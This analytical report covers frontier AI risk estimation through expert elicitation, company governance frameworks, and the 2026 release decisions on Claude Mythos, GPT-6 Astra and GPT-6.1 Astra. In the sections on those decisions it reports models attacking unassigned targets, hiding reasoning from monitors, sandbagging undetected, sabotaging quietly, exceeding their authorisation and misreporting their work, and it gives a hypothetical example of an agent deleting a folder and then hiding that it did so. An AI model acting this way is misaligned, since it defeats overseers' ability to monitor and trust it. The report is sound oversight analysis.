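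To help experts who are not used to probabilities, Murray and colleagues add practice exercises and bring in superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, to question the experts' reasoning. Completing one risk model can still take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

They also checked whether a reviewer would notice false probabilities. Before asking a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, they falsified three of them, along with the written reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and a planted error may be easier to spot than an unintentional one.

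### The Cybench study

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), a small pilot, was the first of these studies to link a benchmark to a risk estimate. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty.

The scenario was a criminal group attacking a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The experts considered only one step of the attack, creating and installing malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of succeeding at this step without AI at 25%. The researchers showed the experts five puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest one its AI model could solve. The experts were to assume that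 the group had already got past the model's safeguards.

The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them for misreading what they were asked. The estimates for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from five people.

| AI available to the attackers | Estimated chance of success |
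|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Leading models at the time | 30–35% |
| A model that can solve all of Cybench | 40–65% |

The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. Their average estimates were close for the easiest puzzle, which the fastest team solved in seven minutes: about 28% and 27%. But for a puzzle that took the fastest team just over four hours, the three remaining experts in Group A estimated 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in Group B both estimated 33%. The average of all five is 48%, about seven points from the nearest individual estimate.

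The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. More puzzles like these would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which measure AI's help more directly by comparing how people perform with and without it.

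The experts talked only within their own groups, so the study cannot show whether the split came from the experts themselves or from their conversations. In a single group, they might have moved closer to agreement without learning anything new.

The procedure had other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion. They saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each one. They also made different assumptions about the company's defences and about whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once.

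The "leading models" in this study were from 2024. By late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half of Cybench. The estimates for highly capable models now matter most, and the experts disagreed much more about those than about the estimates for weaker models.

### The December 2025 cyber-risk models

Later that year the research programme moved from a single step to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the yearly damage without AI, with the best AI of the time, and with AI that could complete every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

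#### The human panel

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers approached 43 experts and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, give ranges and reasons for these 50 estimates, and then revise them in a second round.

The experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread in these quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas a count has no upper limit.

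Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of capability.

#### Simulated experts

For the other eight attacks, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

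A human panel and a simulated panel both worked on the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of counts and damage were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

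The best AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts had reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they had also given narrower ranges than the baseline, which alone lowered the average. That second effect is not evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful.

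#### What a decision-maker can use

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so the estimates exclude the effect of safeguards. The models also assume that defenders do not improve their methods in response. The nine attacks do not cover total cyber risk, which someone deciding on a release would most like to know.

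The models may be more useful for deciding what to investigate next. If experts roughly agree about the chance that an attack succeeds but disagree widely about how many gangs would try, a developer would learn more from studying gangs than from running another hacking test. Writing down numbers also makes mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts ten times as much damage but the yearly figures stay flat, there is good reason to revise it.

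### Language models as substitute panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and one American assessment of five nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over several years. An AI developer may release several models in that time. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested whether language models could replace the whole panel, including the facilitator. Fritz also co-authored the December 2025 report, so their study is not a fully independent check on it.

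Nobody knows the true chance that a hypothetical attack will succeed, so the researchers began with questions that have known answers. They used panels that each consisted of five expert roles played by one language model. They gave each panel the published scores of various AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score and asked the panel to predict it.

With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other scores. Hiding the names of the agents and benchmarks made the predictions much worse, which suggests that the panels had been using relevant information.

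These results show that language models can predict benchmark scores. Predicting harm is a different task, and it includes the step on which the human experts in the Cybench study disagreed.

The researchers also repeated three human studies. On the Cybench questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group. On the ransomware questions, the language models were close to the human experts on probabilities but not on counts. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the models' central estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human estimate. The panels tended to differ most from the humans on questions furthest beyond what anyone has observed, which is also where people making a decision about a new frontier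 model would most need help.

One disagreement between the simulated and human experts came from an ambiguous question. The briefing for the ransomware study stated that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures, although the question asked only about the size of a payment. After the researchers reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human ones. Rerunning a human panel to fix the question would have been much harder. The strongest practical reason to use language models therefore seems to be that they could find faults in the questions before human experts spend weeks answering them.

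### When five experts disagree

Analysts have to choose how to combine the experts' final estimates, and the choice can determine the decision. Suppose a developer's limit is a 5% chance that a release will lead to a serious incident within a year, and five experts estimate that chance at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%. The median estimate is 3%, which is within the limit, but the mean is 10.2%, which exceeds it.

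The developer could go ahead based on the median, or middle value, of 3%, but not based on the mean of 10.2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five figures' product, is 4.1%.

If the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean gives the overall chance of an incident. The December 2025 models work this way, giving every expert equal weight. The median protects the result from one careless or dishonest answer, but it would also stay at 3% if the fifth expert had said 99%. That is a serious flaw if only that expert knows about a real danger.

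Even if the developer weights the experts, the mean stays above 5% unless the fifth expert counts for less than about a quarter as much as each of the others. The developer would need a good reason to discount one person that heavily, and should decide how to combine the answers before seeing them.

When one expert's estimate differs sharply from the others, it helps to find out why. In the first round of the Cybench study, one expert gave 75% for the easiest puzzle, while everyone else gave between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert's estimate fell to 30%. The published table doesn't include the reasons for either figure, so a reader can't tell whether the expert had misunderstood the question or had given in to the group.

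### Overconfidence

An expert is overconfident if the truth falls outside their ranges more often than it should. Murray and colleagues could not measure this directly in their December 2025 study because nobody knows the true values. Instead, they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect if everyone had the same information. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some barely adjusted their confidence when they disagreed with the group.

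This test is limited because the whole panel could be wrong together, and an expert with better evidence than the others has no reason to be less sure.

Lorenz and Fritz compared their simulated experts' ranges with real benchmark scores. The ranges contained the real score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, even though the central estimates were good. A developer that used the top of such a range as its worst case would often be wrong.

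Rare disasters are another difficulty, because the December models require estimates of uncertainty about average damage. People find it hard to allow for an event that is very unlikely but a thousand times worse than usual. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates total risk when rare disasters matter, and recommend modelling such events separately.

### Shared blind spots

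Averaging experts' estimates works best when the experts make different mistakes. If they trained in the same field, read the same briefing and rely on the same benchmark, they may all overlook the same thing. Their agreement will then make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

The problem is worse for simulated panels. In the first round of the repeated ransomware study, answers differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between expert roles played by the same language model, and by 4.8 between language models playing the same role. After discussion, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models hardly changed. Five roles played by one model therefore provide much less than five independent opinions. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and the differences between language models, because the final spread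 is too narrow.

Including people from other fields may help identify overlooked risks. In 2026, a team studying a coding agent compared its safety argument with official British guidance on human insiders who betray their employers. The team found that it had not considered whether the AI might influence employees or expose systems and data to an outside attacker. A panel of AI specialists might have thought of both risks, but this team did so only after consulting the guidance.

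### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer and may own shares in the company. Outside evaluators can also have a conflict of interest if they hope the company will hire them again or give them access to its next model. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI may have the opposite bias and find it hard to give a low estimate of risk.

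Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who understand the system. Pierre-François Gimenez, who co-wrote the Cybench study, also took part in its workshop, as the acknowledgements disclose. This overlap shows how small the pool of experts is, though it is not evidence of bias. As a precaution, the researchers put people from the same organisation into different groups and mixed participants from the public and private sectors in each.

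A developer could go further by asking experts to declare their interests before they see the question and by publishing the result with and without its own staff's estimates. Decision-makers should know if removing those estimates would change the decision. Having somebody else choose the panel would also help, since a company can get the answer it wants by choosing experts who already believe it. Disclosure is less effective against self-selection. Only nine of the 43 experts approached for the ransomware study took part, and those with the time and interest may have had different views from the rest.

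### Recording dissent

A report that gives only the panel's average leaves out the most useful information, which is how the experts' estimates differed. In the five-expert example, neither "the panel estimated 3%" nor "the panel estimated 10%" would show that four experts put the risk at or below the limit and one put it at eight times the limit.

A useful record would contain every expert's first and final estimates, the reasons for them, and the evidence that would change each expert's mind. The experts' names can remain confidential. The entry for the fifth expert might read: "My estimate was 40% before and after discussion. The testers gave the model only two hours per task. I would lower my estimate to 10% if the model also failed with 20 hours." The decision-maker could then order the longer test instead of debating how to average the estimates.

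The record should also include the response to each dissent. If the developer decides not to run the longer test, it should explain why, so that a reviewer can later see whether it answered the objection or just overruled it. The Cybench study comes fairly close to this standard because it reports each expert's two estimates and many of the reasons for them.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

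Good estimates are of little use if the person who approves the release does not understand them. This danger is growing as companies make decisions faster and use AI to write more of their safety documents. A safety case used to be evidence that at least the people who wrote it understood the system, but a language model can now produce a convincing one that nobody has fully understood.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method for checking the understanding behind these decisions. The method builds on Assurance 2.0, an approach to reviewing safety cases, and has two main documents.

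The Understanding Basis sets out why the available analysis is good enough for the decision. It covers the safety argument, the evidence behind it, the simplifications it relies on and any conflict with outside knowledge. Reviewers also look for arguments that seem consistent only because someone has left out awkward facts. They have a prompt for checking whether dissenting expert views are "represented or smoothed away".

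The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make this particular decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to do five things, illustrated below using the invented coding agent for hospital software from earlier.

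| Ability | What the decision-maker might have to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how tests and engineers' checks lead to the claim of fewer than one dangerous fault a year |
| Explain | Describe the argument in plain words to a hospital manager |
| Predict | Say what happens to the fault estimate if engineers catch nothing that the tests miss |
| Challenge | Notice that the agent writes both the code and its tests |
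| Revise | Say how the argument would change if people wrote the tests for dose calculations |

In other tests, the decision-maker must defend the case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI has written.

Nobody can understand every detail of a frontier system, so the method allows decision-makers to rely on specialists if they state why they trust those specialists. Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and record whether the decision depends on it. A chief executive may not need to know how a test works internally if only its result matters. But an executive who does not understand an assumption on which the decision depends must come to understand it, justify relying on someone else, or not decide.

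Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks with a team of four, who played domain experts and decision-makers at a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team found that DeepMind's published safety case could not support the proposed use, partly because it dealt with harms far larger than the $10 million the company was prepared to accept. They narrowed the use, added controls, and eventually replaced the deployment decision with the smaller decision of whether to pay for more controls and evidence. Writing the personal statements also revealed gaps in the team's understanding, even though its members had built the case themselves.

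The trial shows that people can produce the documents and that doing so can change a decision. The team devised tests of understanding but did not take them, and nobody has tried them on real decision-makers. It is therefore unknown whether a busy executive could complete the tests in a reasonable time, or whether those who pass make better decisions. An executive could also learn to answer well about one case without getting better at spotting problems in the next.

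### How much weight experts deserve

The missing evidence is mostly about calibration. If experts are well calibrated, events they rate as 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The studies above report how far experts agreed with one another, not how well calibrated they were.

Developers could start by asking experts to predict results that will soon be known. Before an uplift study begins, for example, each expert could estimate how many novices will complete the task with and without the model. Experts could also predict how many safeguard bypasses a red team will find in a month, or how many ransomware attacks the authorities will record next year. These questions resemble those in the risk models, and anyone can check the answers.

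Analysts should compare experts' prediction scores with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will look like the last one. Human experts could also take the prediction test that Lorenz and Fritz gave to language models. If the experts did no better than the simple rule, a developer would have little reason to let their estimates override test results. If some experts did much better than others, an analyst could give their estimates more weight, as the statistician Roger Cooke's established elicitation method does.

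A test of about 20 questions would be enough to expose serious overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer 90% of the time would get at least 15 out of 20 right in about 99% of such tests, while an expert whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time would do so in about 13%.

Putting the same question to several separate panels would also help. If their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, as the two Cybench groups' estimates did, a developer should not treat a result 2 points below its limit as a pass. The developer could use the difference between panels to set its safety margin.

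Checking an expert's calibration takes far more forecasts when the probabilities are small. Suppose an expert rates 100 different events at 1% each, and their true chance is 3%. There is still about a 19% chance that at most one of them will happen and the expert will look well calibrated. No realistic number of forecasts could directly check estimates for catastrophes that might occur once in 10,000 releases. A good record on common events is a reason to take an expert's warning seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept their assurance that a catastrophe is almost impossible.

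## Who makes the decision and what the release decisions of 2026 show

The person who reviews test results and expert estimates and has the authority to approve a frontier AI system's release almost always works for its developer. The companies have published descriptions of how they decide, and in 2026 two of them made difficult decisions in public, so the descriptions can be compared with what happened.

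### Who decides at four companies

The table is based on the companies' 2025 frameworks. The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft rely on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board of directors |
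| Anthropic | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody with a stated veto over a release, though two bodies see the decision first |
| Google DeepMind | Nobody that SaferAI identified | Nobody that SaferAI identified by name | Nobody that SaferAI identified |
| Microsoft | Nobody that SaferAI identified | Senior executives with delegated authority | Nobody that SaferAI identified, though internal auditors may review the process |

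OpenAI's top management can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. The committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a reasoning model from 2024, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

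In the European Union, OpenAI gives oversight of these risks to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. Its Frontier Governance Framework does not explain what would happen if those directors wanted to withhold a model that the American company had approved. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" ask independent experts to help its advisory group assess a deployment, but it does not have to.

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer under its first policy. In the May 2025 edition that SaferAI graded, the officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and makes sure the policy has enough resources. It is unclear whether the officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge them, and one person cannot easily do both. Before deployment, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision and the reports behind it. Staff can report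 breaches anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to the board.

Google DeepMind says "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to its framework, but SaferAI could not tell whether these bodies oversee management or only advise it. Microsoft's framework does not clearly define the duties of its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger group, Alphabet, and Microsoft has a board and internal auditors, so both companies may have fuller processes than they describe. But outsiders still can't tell from these descriptions who would be accountable for a bad release.

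The South Korean company Naver gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk that includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

SaferAI graded 12 companies on 65 criteria, each scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company has defined how it makes go or no-go decisions.

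| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Go or no-go protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | At least 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | At least 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | At least 50% |
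| Naver | 10% | 18% | At least 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices that at least one competitor already follows.

The companies scored far higher on go or no-go protocols than on almost anything else, but every one of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company's framework can therefore specify which executive approves a release without making clear what result should lead that executive to refuse.

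The scores for independent challenge were also low. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit of AI risk. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

SaferAI graded companies' written commitments, but companies may do more or less than they write. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. The researchers also checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was a good one, so a company could score well with a detailed threshold that is much too high.

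SaferAI is not wholly neutral either. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and SaferAI took its benchmark from an earlier paper that shares an author with the study. Another grader, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% where SaferAI gave it 21%, mainly because AI Lab Watch looked at more than the frameworks. The exact ranking matters less than the pattern of missing commitments, which readers can check against the quotations SaferAI published for each score. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

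### Three release decisions

Anthropic made one of the main decisions of 2026, and OpenAI made the other two.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 1 September, released on 3 September | 28 September |
| Decision | Access for selected partners only | Broad release, with advanced cyber work limited to selected testers | No public release |
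| Criterion | A large increase in capabilities, especially in cybersecurity | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk from a model at the Critical level | Staying within its authority and reporting accurately on its work |
| Evidence made public | A system card and a risk report | A system card and several posts | A short statement |
| Reasons beyond safety | Help for defenders | Help for defenders, and broad access to the benefits of AI | None given |
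| Known only from press reports | Nothing essential | Who some of the testers are | The whole decision |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic attributed the restriction to the model's "large increase in capabilities" and offered Mythos to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The forum discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company's statement that its decision did not stem from the policy.

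One participant thought it too pessimistic to read the statement as a sign that the policy had failed to restrict the release, and suggested instead that the model had passed its checks for catastrophic risk and Anthropic restricted it because of a more specific threat. This reading fits the policy better, since cyberattacks are not among the main risks it tracks. Even so, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of a danger for which its own rules had no threshold.

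Under Anthropic's policy, staff test the model and give feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then determines whether it meets the policy, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the system card. That process shows who found that Mythos met the policy, but not who decided to go beyond it. Anthropic presented that decision only as the company's own.

Some people doubted Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit commenters wondered whether it was marketing and compared it with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. Another commenter suggested that the model might be too expensive to offer widely. None of them offered evidence, but Anthropic could have addressed the question of expense by publishing the cost of running the model alongside its safety reasons.

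Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The company counted 7 April as the release date for Mythos. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion came late because the launch partners had access well before then. The policy does not define "public release", and the author sees no principled reason to count access for 40 additional organisations but not the partners' earlier access. The author concludes that Anthropic probably broke its policy. The wording leaves room for Anthropic to disagree, which is a problem because the company can then decide when its duty to disclose begins by choosing what counts as a release.

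Restricting outside access to Mythos also reduced only one risk, misuse by outsiders. Anthropic was using the model heavily for its own coding and data generation, and in its risk report it examines whether such a model could tamper with the company's systems or distort the results of safety research. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urge policymakers to concentrate on this danger. If they are right, the more important decision was to let Anthropic's staff use Mythos in February.

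#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a threshold for the danger it found in Astra. In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It released Astra four weeks after the announcement.

To justify the release, OpenAI had to address the risk that criminals would use the model and the risk that the model would attack something on its own. To test for the second risk, it adapted the hardest tasks from the cyber test whose agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation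 of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitors what a model writes while it reasons, and Astra has more control over that text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors.

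OpenAI answered that these results came mostly from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was better behaved overall. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the company relies on monitoring as a second layer of protection in case good behaviour in tests does not carry over to real use. Weaker monitoring would matter most if Astra behaved well in a test because it recognised the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

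OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own product, but it did not explain how it weighed that evidence in either its announcement of 1 September or its release-day overview. Neither document reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone dissented, or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. OpenAI had at least confirmed that the committee and the board reviewed the assessment of o1, a much less dangerous model.

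Beyond safety, OpenAI argued that defenders could find and fix flaws and that AI's advantages should be widely available. It did not discuss jobs, competition or the balance of power between governments and companies in either document. That last subject would have been relevant because, according to Fortune (2026), the US government was among the "alpha testers" with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities, along with companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. Fortune also reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. A reviewer applying a political criterion would have asked who received the capability, on what terms, and whether anyone could check how they used it.

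#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra's successor is the clearest refusal of the three and has the least public evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported it first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

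Exceeding authority and misreporting actions are each more dangerous when an agent does both. For example, an agent might delete a folder it was only supposed to read because doing so made the task easier, then report that it had only read the folder. The user would not know to restore the files.

Jain also described a trade-off. A model that gives up at every obstacle will rarely exceed its authority but will be of little use, and GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models. OpenAI seems to have refused to let that improvement offset the other faults, which would mean it treated scope as a veto criterion. Without scores or a stated minimum, however, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a firm minimum or judged the balance slightly wrong this time.

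People outside OpenAI also can't tell whether the new model was more likely to exceed its authority than the Astra already on sale. If it was, the decision was easy. If the two were about equally likely to do so, OpenAI must have raised its standard since early September, and customers might reasonably ask whether the older model would meet the new standard.

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but had little information with which to assess it. Fazl Barez of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what its terms meant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. He added that tests of a single agent may not predict how a group will behave,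 so a small tendency to ignore limits could grow when many agents work together.

The statement doesn't identify who made the decision, and Jain gave no legal, economic, political or social reason for it. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. Either could have encouraged caution, but there is no evidence that either changed the decision.

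### The case for leaving the decision to developers

The people who build a model know things about it that an outsider would need months to learn, and they can act at once. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of forming it and paused some of its work without waiting for permission. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of a danger its written policy did not cover, and a regulator with a fixed list of criteria might have had no grounds to intervene.

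David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, believes that companies should manage any safety risks. Others who oppose a slowdown fear that restrictions on American research would let China move ahead. A practical argument against outside testing is that each tester is another place from which somebody could steal a dangerous model.

All three decisions also required the developer to give something up. A company that cared only about revenue would have found reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

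### The case against self-judgement

A developer that assesses its own model has a conflict of interest, because it has already paid for the training, promised the product to customers and investors, and watched competitors prepare theirs. Under that pressure, even honest staff may be a little too ready to accept a reassuring explanation of an ambiguous test result.

xAI shows how a company can change the standard. SaferAI notes that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had a good reason, but it was the only judge of whether it did.

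Barez welcomed OpenAI's restraint over GPT-6.1 Astra but does not want such choices to depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments to lead in setting enforceable limits. Barez also warns that companies could capture outside evaluators, so giving them the decision would not automatically make it independent.

The two sides are partly talking about different powers. Speed and inside knowledge are most valuable when a company needs to stop a release, a power nobody seriously proposes taking away, and independence is most valuable when the company wants to go ahead with one. A rule could let any developer withhold a model on its own authority but require someone else's agreement before it released one above a certain level of danger. Every example of fast action in August and September 2026 would still have been possible under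 that rule.

The rule would have drawbacks. An outside reviewer may be too cautious, because it is blamed for approving a harmful model but rarely for delaying a useful one. It would also need enough skilled staff to review models from several developers at once.

### Forms of outside review

#### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to submit its models to external evaluation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. OpenAI's later agreement with four outside evaluators allows for embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work inside the company during development instead of receiving a finished model shortly before launch.

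An evaluator who sees training data and early versions of a model can notice problems that a final test would miss, but this access doesn't include the authority to stop a release. If the evaluator objected, the company could release the model anyway. The evaluator's influence would then depend on being free to tell the public, and all 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on the commitment to allow this.

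#### Voluntary government review

OpenAI chose to involve government agencies in testing Astra, but nothing in its announcement gave them the power to refuse the release. The agencies can draw on classified knowledge about attackers that no company has, so their tests are more informative than a private firm's in some areas.

The US government also gained early access to one of the most capable hacking tools. An agency that wants to use such a tool may be reluctant to recommend that nobody have it. Separating the officials who test a model from those who will use it would reduce this conflict of interest.

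Many governments could not currently do this work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August and found most of them weaker in safety evaluation, verification and accountability than in setting up institutions. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents and near misses. The contributors include staff from AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, and a country may have capacities it does not publicise. Still, requiring government approval would achieve little if the agency has no staff who can evaluate the evidence.

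#### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Those three measures closely match the gaps SaferAI found, and companies that kept the promise would improve on their 2025 frameworks. But no court can enforce the accord, and a signatory could choose a lenient auditor.

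Illinois's audit law relies on a legal duty instead of a promise. Under either a law or an accord, an audit's value depends on what the auditor examines. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that policy, an auditor could check when Mythos's launch partners first received access and whether Anthropic published its risk discussion on time, but could not object that a threshold was too high or that a safeguard did not work.

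OpenAI's 2025 framework provided for outside checks of its security controls but not for an audit of whether the company followed the framework as a whole. An audit of both procedure and substance would need people who can evaluate models as well as people who can check records.

#### A fixed testing period before internal use

Outside review usually focuses on public releases, although a model can do damage inside the company before it is released. One proposal would require a fixed period of testing before staff may use a new model.

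Both companies have taken steps to check models before using them internally. Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to assess Mythos's alignment before internal use. *joanv's shortform*, a forum thread, questions whether that was long enough and points out that internal use began on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new policy took effect, which left it unclear which rules applied. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before most staff could use it as a coding agent.

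A fixed testing period protects testers from pressure to finish early, and outsiders can easily check whether a company observed it. But the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing was done. If a model does something seriously unauthorised once in 10,000 tasks and testers can run 1,000 tasks a day, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the problem in one day and a 95% chance in 30 days. A company that can run 30,000 tasks a day has the same 95% chance in one day.

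Specifying both a minimum time and a minimum amount of testing would therefore be better, since people would still need time to read the results and argue about them. Neither requirement would be enough for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, which is a reason to keep access limited for a while after the minimum period ends.

### What three decisions can and cannot show

The decisions show that a frontier developer will sometimes hold back a model it could have sold, and that the published frameworks were poor guides to what the companies would do. Anthropic restricted Mythos for a reason outside its policy. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under a standard for which it has published no minimum score. Only Astra's restrictions followed from a threshold published beforehand, and OpenAI had not yet settled which safeguards it would require.

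It is much harder to learn how often companies refuse to release a model. A developer that refuses to release six of 20 models in a year but announces only one refusal has the same public record of refusals as a developer that refuses one of 20 and announces it. A cautious company may even look more reckless than its rivals if it stops dangerous projects early and never mentions them.

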